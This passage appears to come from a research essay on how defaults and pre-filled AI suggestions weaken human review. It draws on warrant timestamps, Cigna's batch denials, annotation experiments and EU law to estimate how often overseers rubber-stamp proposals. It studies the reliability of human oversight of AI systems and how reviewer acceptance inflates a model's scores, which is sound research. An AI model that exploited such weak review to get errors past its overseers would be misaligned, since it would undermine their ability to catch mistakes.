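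Like the corrections, trials run by governments suggest that published studies overstate the effects of nudges. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with 126 trials by two American "nudge units", which test such ideas for public agencies. The academic trials raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, and the government trials, which covered 23 million people, raised it by 1.4. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples. This is a good reason to distrust a striking result from a small nudge experiment, but it is weaker evidence about defaults, because the government trials mostly tested reworded letters, reminders and simpler forms.

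A designer therefore can't learn much from the average about how a pre-filled form will affect a bookkeeper. The designer can learn more from large studies that show why people keep a default and whether those reasons apply to the bookkeeper.

### Three explanations

Psychologists usually give three reasons why people stay with a default. Keeping it takes less effort than choosing. People may also treat it as a recommendation, assuming that whoever set it thought it suited them. Finally, the default becomes a reference point, so people judge the alternatives by what they would give up, and losses weigh more heavily than gains.

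Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each study was likely to have triggered an implied recommendation, a reference point and effort. Effects were larger where the coders saw an implied recommendation or a reference point, by about 0.3 standard deviations per point on their scales. Effects did not vary with the effort rating, but that result is weak because few of the studies deliberately varied effort. Governments do vary it. Chile, for example, first let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement.

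Ratings of this kind can only suggest a cause. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, ran a field experiment designed to separate several possible causes. They worked with Roshan, then Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator, which paid its staff through their phones. The experiment gave 949 employees savings accounts. A lottery set each employee's default contribution at 0% or 5% of salary, and the company's matching contribution at 0%, 25% or 50% of whatever the employee saved. Employees could change their own contribution at any time to anything between 0% and 10% of salary.

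After two months, the employees with the 5% default were 40 percentage points more likely to be saving. Offering the 50% match had about the same effect. An implied recommendation can't explain the default's effect, because staff knew that the lottery had picked their default. Only six of the employees who did not start at 5% actively chose that rate, and most who opted in chose 10%.

The effort of switching wasn't the obstacle either, since a call, text message, email or visit to the personnel department was enough, and most employees knew this. Forgetfulness explained little, as a text message with the current rate and the number to call led fewer than 3% to switch. When a member of the personnel department offered, in a telephone consultation, to calculate what different rates would yield, 11.5% switched. Of these 54 employees, 47 had asked for help with the calculation. Some may have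 asked because they were already inclined to change, but the contrast with the reminders suggests that the hard part was working out which rate to choose. Employees who put more weight on the present than on the future were also less likely to switch. Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that people kept postponing the thinking the decision required.

A bookkeeper with a form open has less scope to postpone the decision, unless silence counts as approval. Working out an answer still takes effort, so putting the delivery note beside the invoice will probably help her more than a reminder that she can edit the amount. Her default comes from an assistant that is usually right, which gives her a reason to defer that the Afghan employees lacked, since a lottery set theirs. The lottery result may therefore understate how much a default would influence her.

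### When the same people are asked outright

After six months, Roshan ended the matching payments and asked every employee to decide whether to keep saving. This time there was no default, so their answers can be used to check which preferences the earlier defaults had hidden.

| Employer's match in the trial | Saving after two months, default 0% | Saving after two months, default 5% | Chose to save when asked, formerly default 0% | Chose to save when asked, formerly default 5% |
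|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 48% | 34% | 50% |
| 25% | 27% | 71% | 39% | 46% |
| 50% | 57% | 86% | 48% | 56% |

The relevant employees are those without a match, because the later question offered no match either. With a default of 0%, one employee in 161 had opted in. When asked later, 34% of that group said yes. Taking 34% as the unaided rate, surviving judgment (s) was about 0.02 under the default "don't save". Under the default "save", 52% of employees were not saving, compared with 66% who would decline if asked, so s was about 0.79.

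An analyst with only the opt-in figures would have concluded that nobody at Roshan wanted the account. As in the organ donation experiment, the default "no" concealed more than the default "yes". Part of this asymmetry may arise because an interviewer asked the question face to face, and people may say they want to save, or to donate organs, to make a good impression. Preferences may also have changed in the six months that had passed. Still, the difference is more than fiftyfold, large enough to allow for sizeable effects of this kind.

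The 5% default is also a pre-filled amount. By the end of February, 54% of the employees who started at 5% had changed it. Almost nobody picked 5% unprompted, so nearly all of the 46% who kept it would not have chosen it themselves, and s is about 0.54.

### Default plans that fit badly

If people keep defaults because thinking takes effort, they should think harder when a default is bad for them. An overseer would then let small errors pass but catch big ones. Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2023), in *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects*, tested this explanation using Medicare Part D, the American programme that insures older people for prescription drugs. If people on low incomes do not choose a private plan, the programme randomly assigns them one that costs them nothing. The plans differ mainly in which drugs they cover.

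Eighty-four percent of the new members went along with the random plan. Most could choose from at least five free plans, as well as paid ones, so a random pick would match their own choice at most about one time in five. That puts p at no more than roughly 0.2 and s between 0.16 and 0.20. After five years, only 45% had ever opted out.

When a plan's price rises above the limit for free coverage, members who do nothing are moved to another plan at random instead of staying where they are. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues compared members of plans priced just above and just below that limit. The change of default raised the share who switched plans from almost zero to 97%, although some could have stayed for as little as $2 a month. Their drug spending fell by 6.4% on average, with marked declines in valuable drugs for chronic conditions.

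Some members were assigned by chance to a plan that covered few of the drugs they had been taking. Those with the worst-fitting plans cut their drug consumption by 12.6%, compared with 4.3% for members whose plans covered more of their drugs. Yet they were only 2.3 percentage points more likely to choose a plan for themselves. Where the available plans differed most, being assigned a poorly fitting plan cut consumption by nearly 30%, but the increase in members choosing their own plan was about as small.

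The cost of choosing could explain this only if 3.4% of members faced no cost, 92.4% faced a cost of more than $1,040, and hardly anyone fell in between. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues considered this implausible and also examined members who lost their plans more than once. If costs were divided that sharply, about 4% of these members would choose actively on some occasions and not on others, but 26.5% did. In their model, lasting differences between people explain a third of the variation in attention, and passing circumstances explain the rest.

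The simple model in the theory section assumes that δ is the same whether the default is right or wrong, and that was approximately true here. The result also limits what a company could gain by hiring only attentive overseers, because the same person is attentive on one occasion and not on another.

Unlike overseers, the members were sent a letter about their plan, and their silence counted as consent. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues point out that people in laboratory and survey experiments pay much more attention when the stakes rise, and suggest that such experiments focus attention by putting the decision in front of participants. A consulted bookkeeper is between the plan members and the experiment participants, because the form is in front of her but she loses nothing if the amount is wrong.

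### From savers to overseers

There is usually no single right savings rate. Someone who leaves the default of 5% in place may have thought about it and found it good enough, and no document could prove them wrong. The glassware invoice does have a right answer, which the delivery note shows, so accepting the default of €4,800 is an error. A checkable answer also makes it possible to hold the bookkeeper responsible, which ought to make her more careful.

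Time is another difference. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) found in four experiments that defaults had a larger advantage when people had to decide quickly, and a trivial advantage or none when they had more time. This is encouraging for counterfactual oversight, which can allow minutes or hours for each consulted case. But the default still influenced the Medicare members, who had months. Extra time helps only if people spend it on the decision, and a bookkeeper with a pre-filled form can finish in five seconds.

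People who are responsible for a form that somebody else has filled in offer a closer comparison. They include doctors, taxpayers and survey respondents, as well as the officials who sign off machine scores, whom the next section covers.

### Prescriptions

Electronic prescribing systems often fill in the number of tablets, which the doctor can change before signing. In a study published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2020, Montoy and colleagues varied this default for opioid painkillers at two American emergency departments. The default changed every four weeks, in random order, between 5, 10 and 15 tablets and a blank field. Across 4,320 prescriptions, each extra tablet in the default added 0.19 tablets to the average prescription.

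In the simple model for amounts, that slope is δ, so surviving judgment was about 0.81. This figure doesn't distinguish rubber-stamping from anchoring, but the difference hardly matters for a predictor that learns averages. At this δ, each retraining would remove about four fifths of the predictor's error.

Chiu and colleagues reported a similar offset in *JAMA Surgery* in 2018. A hospital system lowered its default prescription for painkillers after surgery from 30 pills to 12. The share of prescriptions for exactly 30 pills fell from 39.7% to 12.9%, and the share for exactly 12 rose from 2.1% to 24.6%. If δ was the same for both defaults, these changes give estimates of 0.27 and 0.23. This was a before-and-after comparison, so growing concern about opioids may have contributed to the changes.

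Doctors thus accepted the number without thinking perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the time, while Medicare members accepted a random plan about four fifths of the time. A doctor has to sign the prescription, is answerable for it and has just seen the patient. She also writes so many prescriptions that she probably has a usual number in mind. Her form is pre-filled but editable, whereas Medicare members accepted their plan by doing nothing.

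Doctors can accept a default drug almost every time when they have no reason to resist it. The University of Pennsylvania's health system changed its prescribing software so that doctors got the generic version of a drug unless they ticked a box for the brand. Patel and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2016 that generic prescribing rose from 75.3% to 98.4%. With the earlier rate as the baseline, s is about 0.06. Few patients lost anything, because a generic contains the same active ingredient and costs less. The overall s doesn't measure whether the lost disagreements were worth having.

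In 2013 the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, a state agency that collects reports of medical errors, analysed 324 reports involving default values in health record software. In 200 of them a treatment was scheduled for the wrong time, and in 71 the dose was wrong. A common cause was that staff had not changed a default that did not suit the patient. The reports can't be used to calculate how often staff miss unsuitable defaults, because nobody knows how many they corrected in the same period. But they do show that training and legal responsibility don't prevent every error of this kind.

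### Tax returns

In Denmark the tax authority fills in tax returns with what employers, banks and others have reported, and taxpayers must correct any errors or omissions. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven and colleagues worked with the authority to audit about half of a random sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The auditors found hardly any understatement of income that others had reported, but a good deal in the amounts that taxpayers had to supply themselves.

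This doesn't show that people overlook what a form leaves out, because omitting income saves tax, and a taxpayer who understates a wage that the employer has already reported will get caught. Deductions are a better test because a taxpayer who omits one loses money. Gillitzer and Skov (2018) studied a 2008 Danish reform, after which charities reported donations and the tax authority filled in the deduction. The number of people claiming it roughly doubled. Many donors had apparently been giving up money they were entitled to rather than fill in a line.

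An omission can be harder to catch than a wrong figure. If the assistant's form for the glassware invoice has a pre-filled total and an empty line for damage, the bookkeeper can at least compare the total with the delivery note. But the empty line suggests that nothing was damaged, and if she leaves it empty, the predictor records a zero that nobody entered.

### Survey answers from last time

Long-running surveys interview the same people every year or so, and interviewers often read out the previous answer before asking whether it still holds. This helps people remember and prevents spurious changes, such as when someone describes the same job in different words. The earlier answer works as a default, since a plain "yes" keeps it.

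The organisers of a German labour market survey mistakenly loaded incorrect information about some respondents' earlier answers for a question on welfare benefits, and interviewers read it out. Eggs and Jäckle (2015), in *Dependent interviewing and sub-optimal responding*, compared the replies with official records of who had received benefits. A large proportion of these respondents confirmed the false information, even though it concerned their own income.

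The organisers' accidental errors served as planted ones, and the answers could be checked against official records. Few field studies come so close to the overseer's situation. The respondents had less at stake than a bookkeeper approving a payment, but they knew the subject better than she knows any one delivery.

Eggs and Jäckle found that respondents with complicated benefit histories, whose true answers were hardest to reconstruct, were more likely to confirm the false statements. They found little sign that carelessness was the cause, since respondents who took shortcuts elsewhere in the interview were no more likely to confirm them. If overseers behave in the same way, δ will be highest on difficult cases, where a weak predictor is also most likely to be wrong.

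## Records of officials signing off prepared decisions

Courts, insurers, police forces and job centres keep logs of the prepared decisions their officials sign, and researchers and journalists have obtained some of these logs. Nobody knows what the officials would have decided without a proposal, so acceptance rates alone cannot distinguish rubber-stamping from real agreement. Other details, especially the time each decision took, can sometimes help distinguish them.

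De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) compiled the fullest record, in *Unwarranted Warrants*, from the timestamps of Utah's electronic search warrant system. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. The other two records, both from AlgorithmWatch, are more limited. *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* covers a system that Spanish police use to estimate the danger to women who report a violent partner. *Poland* gives early statistics on software that sorted unemployed people into groups.

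| Case | What the official does | Decisions | Accepted | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search warrants, Utah, 2017–2020 | Reads a police officer's application; approves a mostly pre-filled warrant, or denies it with a reason | 33,465 | 93% at first submission, 98% in the end | Median 3 min 3 s |
| Insurance claims, Cigna, two months of 2022 | Signs batches of denials that software has proposed | Over 300,000 denials | Unknown; the count covers only denials | Average 1.2 s |
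| Risk to women, Spain | Keeps a calculated risk level or raises it | Unknown | 95% | Unknown |
| Job-centre profiles, Poland, 2014–2019 | Accepts or refuses a calculated profile | Unknown | Just over 99% | Unknown |

### Seconds per signature

Cigna's PXDX system checks each claim against a list of the diagnoses for which the company accepts a given test or treatment. If the patient's diagnosis is not on the list, the software marks the claim for denial and a company doctor signs the denial. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former employees told ProPublica that Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 at a time took only 10 seconds.

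At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials add up to about 100 hours of doctors' time. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which would take one working week at that speed.

We can't tell from these figures how many proposed denials the doctors refused to sign, but the number hardly matters. For an easy claim, an experienced doctor may need only a second or two to see that a test does not fit a diagnosis, but a doctor who signs 50 denials at once has not spent even that long on each. If the former employees are right, this is rubber-stamping in the strict sense, and δ is close to 1 by design. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team created the list, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these denials.

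Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. According to a later ProPublica article, Cigna complained after publication that the reporters had described refusals to pay as refusals of care, though they had not. Two Cigna members have since sued in California, alleging that the company does not review claims thoroughly, fairly and objectively, The Hospitalist reported.

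A 2014 company presentation fits the former employees' version better. Cigna was then paying every claim for one nerve test, and officials estimated that adding the test to the list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. They made the estimate before any doctor had considered those claims, presumably assuming that the doctors would go along with the list.

Cigna also expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient who did was a doctor whose $350 blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. One case doesn't show how often the list is wrong, but if Cigna learns of errors only through appeals, it will learn of very few of them.

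In Utah, a police officer applies for a search warrant by choosing a template, typing in the facts and submitting a sworn statement. A judge opens the file and decides on screen whether it shows probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to expect evidence of a crime in the place to be searched. The judge has to give a reason to deny the application, but approves it by submitting a warrant that the system has already mostly filled in.

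Three minutes is a short time for this, and it is an upper limit, because it covers everything the judge does between opening the file and deciding, including unrelated tasks. One application in ten took a minute or less. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time search in which the police could enter without knocking. The officer's justification was nearly 2,700 words long, so reading all of it would have required a speed of about 3,500 words a minute. Adults usually read about 240. Across all approved applications, the correlation between length and review time was only 0.07. The relationship was stronger once the researchers controlled for the judge and the type of warrant, but even then ten extra words added only about a second, which is a skimming pace.

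Court officials had already told The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) that quick approvals can have innocent explanations. A judge who has already rejected an application needs to check only the correction, and officers in a large investigation may submit the same facts several times. The results barely changed when de Figueiredo and colleagues excluded resubmissions, near-duplicates and routine drink-driving cases, or ignored standard wording. They conclude that judges skimmed at least half of the approved applications or did not read them in full.

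Judges who approved warrants quickly may still have skimmed the facts, which is different from rubber-stamping. Among the warrants approved within a minute, the median review took 43 seconds and the median application contained 438 words of actual facts, which a practised reader could just about skim in that time.

The Utah Judiciary says that the study rests on inaccurate data and that judges spend about 12 minutes on each warrant, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). Both figures could be right, because the Judiciary's 12 minutes is a mean and the study's three minutes is a median, which means that half of the reviews took three minutes or less. A few applications that stayed open for hours pull the mean far above the median. In the researchers' data, the mean is nearly 23 minutes, or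 nine without 17 extreme cases.

The judges denied about 6% of first submissions. They spent a median of seven minutes on each denial, compared with under three on an approval, though part of that difference may be the time it takes to write a reason. De Figueiredo and his co-authors take the denials as evidence against pure rubber-stamping, which seems right for the judges as a group.

It may not be right for every judge. Some approved almost everything, while colleagues in the same district approved less than 80%. If two such judges received the same mix of applications, and the stricter one denied only those that deserved it, the lenient judge's s would be close to zero. In reality the mix differs. Police officers told the researchers that they sometimes hold an application back until a more favourable judge is on duty. If anything, this sends the weaker applications to the lenient judges,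 so those judges ought to deny more.

The researchers also read 231 randomly chosen approved applications. They had expected most approvals to be justified, and they found several that were not. Much of the agreement is therefore probably deserved, and the harm from hasty review is concentrated in a minority of cases. One such case came from a separate sample of very fast approvals. The pre-filled field for the premises to be searched contained "a rose gold iPhone". The judge approved the application after 39 seconds, and the same words went into the warrant. Because the warrant did not name the phone's owner, on its face it allowed the police to seize anybody's rose gold iPhone.

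The electronic form probably did not cause the haste. In a study published in 1985, observers sat in on 84 warrant proceedings and recorded a median length of two minutes and twelve seconds. A judge who hears only the police's side, from officers she deals with regularly, can approve quickly without software.

### High acceptance without a clock

VioGén calculates a risk level from a questionnaire that a police officer fills in. The level determines what protection the woman gets, from an occasional discreet check to an alarm button. The officer can raise the calculated level by hand, but keeps it in 95% of cases. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* concludes that an algorithm is in effect making the decision. Eticas, which audits algorithms, worked from outside the system with a charity for survivors of domestic violence. The ministry had not taken up Eticas' offer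 of a free internal audit, according to the full report (Eticas, 2024).

The 95% is weak support for that conclusion. AlgorithmWatch traces it to a 2014 study. Spanish officials gave The New York Times about the same figure a decade later, in an article The Star reprinted as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), so people may be repeating a single old measurement. The officer also answers the questionnaire herself, so her judgment may already be in the answers. If she thinks the woman is in danger, she can answer accordingly and then agree with the result.

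According to the AI Incident Database's account of the audit, officers raise the calculated level less often when they feel overworked. A heavy workload does not make the calculated levels more accurate, so if the pattern is real, overworked officers sometimes leave a level unchanged without judging whether it is correct. The evidence is thin, since Eticas acknowledges that its sample of victims and lawyers was not representative.

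The outcomes show that some of the risk levels officers reviewed were wrong. According to Spain's Interior Ministry, 14% of the women rated low risk and 8% of those rated negligible risk reported further harm. A judicial review of 98 killings found that 55 of the women had been rated low or negligible risk. These figures do not show how officers would have rated the same women without VioGén, and some of the violence may have been impossible to foresee.

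Poland's job centres provide better evidence of rubber-stamping because they were also asked what they thought of the profiling software. It scored each unemployed person on 24 items and assigned one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could apply for. About 30% ended up in the third profile, for which many offices had little to offer. The clerk could accept or refuse the result, but GISWatch's *E-government in the welfare state* (2016) notes that clerks could change it only in exceptional circumstances. They did so in just under 1% of cases. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if a change was later questioned. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, so clerks who accepted a result did not necessarily agree with it.

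Even here, the override rate leaves out some of the clerks' influence on the profiles. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that clerks in some offices adjusted the profile to suit the unemployed person's expectations. The interview made this easy because a clerk had to match what the person said about the main obstacle to finding work with one of 22 set answers. A different choice could change the score, so she could get the profile she wanted without pressing "refuse".

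For a system that learns from human answers, this is worse than an ordinary accepted default. If the bookkeeper got the right payment by changing the number of crates on the invoice, the predictor would record its answer as correct even though the delivery described on the altered invoice never took place.

Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the profiling in 2018, saying that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data it could use. The government dropped the profiling the following year.

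### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The best-known evidence that officials can resist a machine comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When somebody calls the county's hotline about suspected child abuse or neglect, a worker decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, a program has also given the worker a score from 1 to 20. The score is an estimate, based on the county's records on the family, of how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years. The highest scores lead to an investigation by default, and only a supervisor can approve an exception.

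For a time, a technical fault gave the program some wrong inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores. They could then compare calls with the same displayed score but different correct scores, as if someone had planted errors in the workers' normal caseload. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

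A worker who ignored the scores completely would produce the same pattern, because her decisions would follow the facts of each call. De-Arteaga and her colleagues had therefore first checked whether the program influenced decisions, and found that they changed after the county introduced it. So the workers seem to have used the scores and still noticed some of the bad ones. The study gives no value for s, because nobody judged the same calls without a score.

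Later research also found that the workers used their own judgment. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared four years of decisions with what the program alone would have decided. The gap between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation was nine percentage points with the workers deciding, and would have been 20 points with the program alone.

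Allegheny's workers had information that the program lacked. They had spoken to the caller, while the score was based on administrative records and did not reflect the allegation itself. They could also look up the family's history and notice when a score did not fit it. Cigna's doctors, by contrast, reportedly did not open the files, and Utah's judges had little information beyond the officer's own account.

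But information can't be the whole explanation, because Polish clerks had interviewed the people they were profiling and still almost never overrode the results. They lacked time and the freedom to disagree. In Allegheny, it was the worker's job to decide about the call, and the score was one thing to consider. Even under the rule for the highest scores, workers had a normal way to object, through a supervisor. Polish clerks were afraid of their supervisors. The two agencies differ in many other ways, so this comparison suggests that authority matters but cannot show how much.

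The interfaces also differed. A score of 14 came with no default decision, so for most calls the worker still had to decide for herself. This is more like a suggestion beside a blank form than an approve/reject button. The highest scores did have a default, and there too workers were less likely to go along with a wrong score. It would be unwise to expect the same from a bookkeeper who sees only "Send €4,800?" and two buttons.

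### What the law counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based *solely* on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, for example where a law permits such decisions. Under guidance that Europe's data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid the rule by having somebody routinely apply automatically generated profiles with no real influence on the result. To count as human involvement, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

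The GDPR does not cover an American insurer's dealings with American patients, but Cigna's batches, as ProPublica describes them, would fail this test because the doctors considered no data. The Polish clerks are a harder case because they had the power to refuse a profile, but the rules and their supervisors discouraged them from using it.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the practices of SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for banks. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it when deciding whether to lend. Scoring can therefore count as an automated decision even when a bank employee formally takes the last step.

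More recent guidance focuses on how organisations set up the review. EDPS (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, warns that adding a human does not by itself improve outcomes and should not be used to deflect responsibility. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide to the GDPR's requirements, addresses both the people who design the review step and those who carry it out. Police work such as VioGén falls under a separate EU directive with a similar rule on automated decisions.

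The EU's AI Act of 2024 explicitly addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 requires the makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in policing, public benefits and hiring, to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stay aware of this bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An on-screen warning might satisfy the awareness requirement, but being aware of the bias does not remove it.

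The GDPR's rule has applied since May 2018. The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 14, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing and public benefits. In December 2026, Article 14 covers new high-risk systems only under the original timetable. Systems that public authorities were already using have until August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly. VioGén would probably belong to this group, if its fairly simple formula counts as AI at all. Using an AI assistant to pay invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 would not protect the bookkeeper's judgment on either timetable.

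Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies demand, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable because a human is formally in charge. Green proposes that agencies show in advance that an algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works. The Allegheny study suggests that Green's conclusion about oversight is too sweeping, but the demand for evidence seems right.

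The GDPR and the AI Act call for reviewers with authority, competence and access to the relevant facts, but neither sets a minimum review time or requires anyone to measure how often reviewers catch a wrong proposal. Utah's judges have the authority and competence, and as many of the relevant facts as the police provide, yet a few of them spend only about a minute on a typical warrant.

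## Experiments on people who judge with a suggested answer in view

People who label text and images for machine learning often start from a model's proposal instead of a blank form, a practice called pre-annotation. They accept or correct the proposal, and developers use the result to train the next model or test the current one. Pre-annotation closely resembles counterfactual oversight with a pre-filled form, and it is easy to study because a second group can label the same material without seeing the proposals. That group's labels provide the unaided agreement, p, which is missing from warrant logs and insurers' records.

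### How far a suggestion moves the answers

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 crowd workers to sort excerpts from recorded conversations by theme. The main experiment used 200 quotes from New Yorkers talking about Covid-19 and vaccination, and 20 possible labels, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. A control group saw only the quotes. Three other groups also saw labels proposed by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. One group saw them in a line of text below the quote, another saw the same line with a note that the labels came from AI, and the third saw them as highlighted options on the form.

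The majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed when people saw no suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they did, depending on the display. All five people agreed on 8% of the proposed labels in the control group and on 38% when the form highlighted them. Two of the three displays only showed suggestions beside a blank form, so a suggestion can influence people's choices even when it isn't pre-filled.

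For majority votes, s is between 0.22 and 0.32. This overstates how far each person moved, because winning over one or two people out of five can change the result of a vote. If everyone had the same chance of choosing every proposed label, a majority rate of 40% would correspond to an individual rate of about 45%, and majority rates of 81% to 87% to individual rates of 68% to 73%. The individual s would then be about 0.5 to 0.6. This estimate is rough because unanimous votes were more common than the calculation predicts, which suggests that some labels were much more obvious than others.

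People who saw GPT-4's labels spent 66 to 79 seconds on a quote, compared with 54 seconds in the control group. The assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain some or all of the difference, so the experiment doesn't show whether suggestions speed people up or slow them down. It does show that people can absorb a model's answers without hurrying. The assisted groups failed simple checks of their understanding no more often than the control group did, and they felt more confident in their work. An auditor checking for hasty reviews, like the three-minute ones by Utah's judges, would have found nothing suspicious.

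Schmarje and colleagues measured the effect on single answers rather than votes. They used an earlier study in which people classified four sets of pictures, with and without a proposed class.

| Pictures | Chose the proposed class, proposal hidden | Chose it, proposal shown | Default effect (points) | s | Effect left after correction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 73.8% | 78.6% | 4.9 | 0.81 | 2.6 |
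| Turkeys | 73.3% | 78.0% | 4.8 | 0.82 | 1.7 |
| Mouse bone | 73.2% | 85.0% | 11.8 | 0.56 | 9.1 |
| Plankton | 86.2% | 91.9% | 5.7 | 0.59 | 4.6 |

The default effect for plankton looks similar to the effect for everyday objects, but s is much lower. Fewer people disagreed with the plankton proposals in the first place, so a drop of less than six points removed about two fifths of the disagreement.

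For each picture, Schmarje and colleagues compared the share of people who chose a class unaided with the share who accepted it when it was proposed. Acceptance rose with the unaided share in nearly a straight line. The line starts at δ, because some people accept even a class that nobody would choose unaided, and ends just under 100%. People who rejected the proposal chose among the remaining classes in roughly the same proportions as unaided people. A simulation built on these rules misplaced 2% to 5% of the answers, compared with 5% to 11% for one that ignored the proposals.

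A single δ is still a simplification. The fitted value for plankton is 0.58, while the averages in the table imply 0.41. Schmarje and colleagues also note that people accept less likely proposals when the pictures are poor. Similarly, German survey respondents with complicated benefit histories were more likely to confirm false statements about themselves.

Their correction reverses the acceptance formula and then blends the result with information about which classes people tend to confuse. It removed 65% of the default effect for turkeys and 46% for everyday objects, but only 23% for mouse bone and 20% for plankton. One reason for the weaker results is that they used a δ of 0.1 for every set, reasoning that nobody can expect to know it precisely in practice, and a setting of 0.1 can't undo an offset of 0.4. In their simulations, reversing the formula also began to help only at around 20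 answers per picture, whereas the bookkeeper gives one answer per consulted invoice. A company could pool similar invoices, but it would have to assume that the bookkeeper accepts all of them equally readily.

### A model graded on its own suggestions

Accepting a model's suggestions also distorts tests that score the model against people's answers. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model assigns wrong labels or misses right ones. The labels scored 0.47 against the control group's majority votes, while the same labels scored 0.79 against the votes of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The score of Meta's Llama 3.1 also rose without any improvement in the model, from 0.44 against the control group to 0.79 against people who had seen Llama's suggestions.

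The suggestions also changed what someone would conclude from the data about New Yorkers. The control group found four quotes in which somebody based a decision about vaccination on data. People who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19. A health department that relied on the second count would think this motive nearly five times as common as one that relied on the first.

Linguists had encountered the problem earlier. Since the early 1990s, many had built their reference collections by correcting a program's output, partly because an influential experiment had found that this was faster and made annotators agree more often. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) tested whether the agreement was real. Five students at MIT, with two months of training and several more of practice, analysed 360 sentences from essays by learners of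 English. They labelled each word with its part of speech, such as "noun", the word it depends on and the type of dependency.

Each sentence got three finished analyses. For one, a student wrote the analysis from scratch and a second student reviewed it. For the other two, students reviewed the output of two different sets of programs without knowing its source. The two sets of programs attached 87.3% and 87.2% of words correctly, measured against the student-written version.

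Each program did much better when scored against the reviewed version of its own output. The programs' measured tagging errors fell by half, and their errors in sentence structure fell by about a third. That puts s at 0.51 for tags and between 0.61 and 0.69 for structure. Each program also beat the other by more than two and a half points in attaching words when both were scored against its own reviewed output. A company that used reviewed answers to choose between two equally good assistants would therefore pick whichever one had filled in the suggested answers.

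Each set of programs also had 24% fewer tagging errors and 11% to 16% fewer structural errors when scored against its rival's reviewed output than when scored against the version students had written. The programs evidently shared some tendencies that reviewers did not correct. Similarly, Llama's labels scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels but only 0.44 against those of unaided people. If the bookkeeper approves one assistant's figures, a second assistant's agreement with them is weak evidence that they are right.

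Most of these lost disagreements were worth having. Where the versions differed, a student who had not worked on the sentence ranked them without knowing their origin, and preferred the version written by students 57% to 64% of the time. That share rose to between 74% and 85% where a reviewer had approved an analysis that only one program had proposed. It was only 52% to 58% where both programs had proposed the analysis, so some of the convergence in those cases may have been harmless.

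### A required click is not an independent judgment

Berzak and colleagues put a "#" at the end of each line to guard against skimming, and reviewers had to delete it to approve the analysis. Reviewers therefore could not accept a line by doing nothing, yet half of the disagreement about tags still disappeared.

The experiment had no version without the mark, so the mark may have prevented an even larger loss. But deleting it proves only that the reviewer reached the line. Likewise, pressing an "approve" button proves only that the bookkeeper saw the payment, since she can press it without working out what the company owes.

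Requiring extra effort for only one of the answers can even make oversight worse. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and people had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong. To reject a figure, half of the participants only had to answer "incorrect", while the other half also had to type the right figure.

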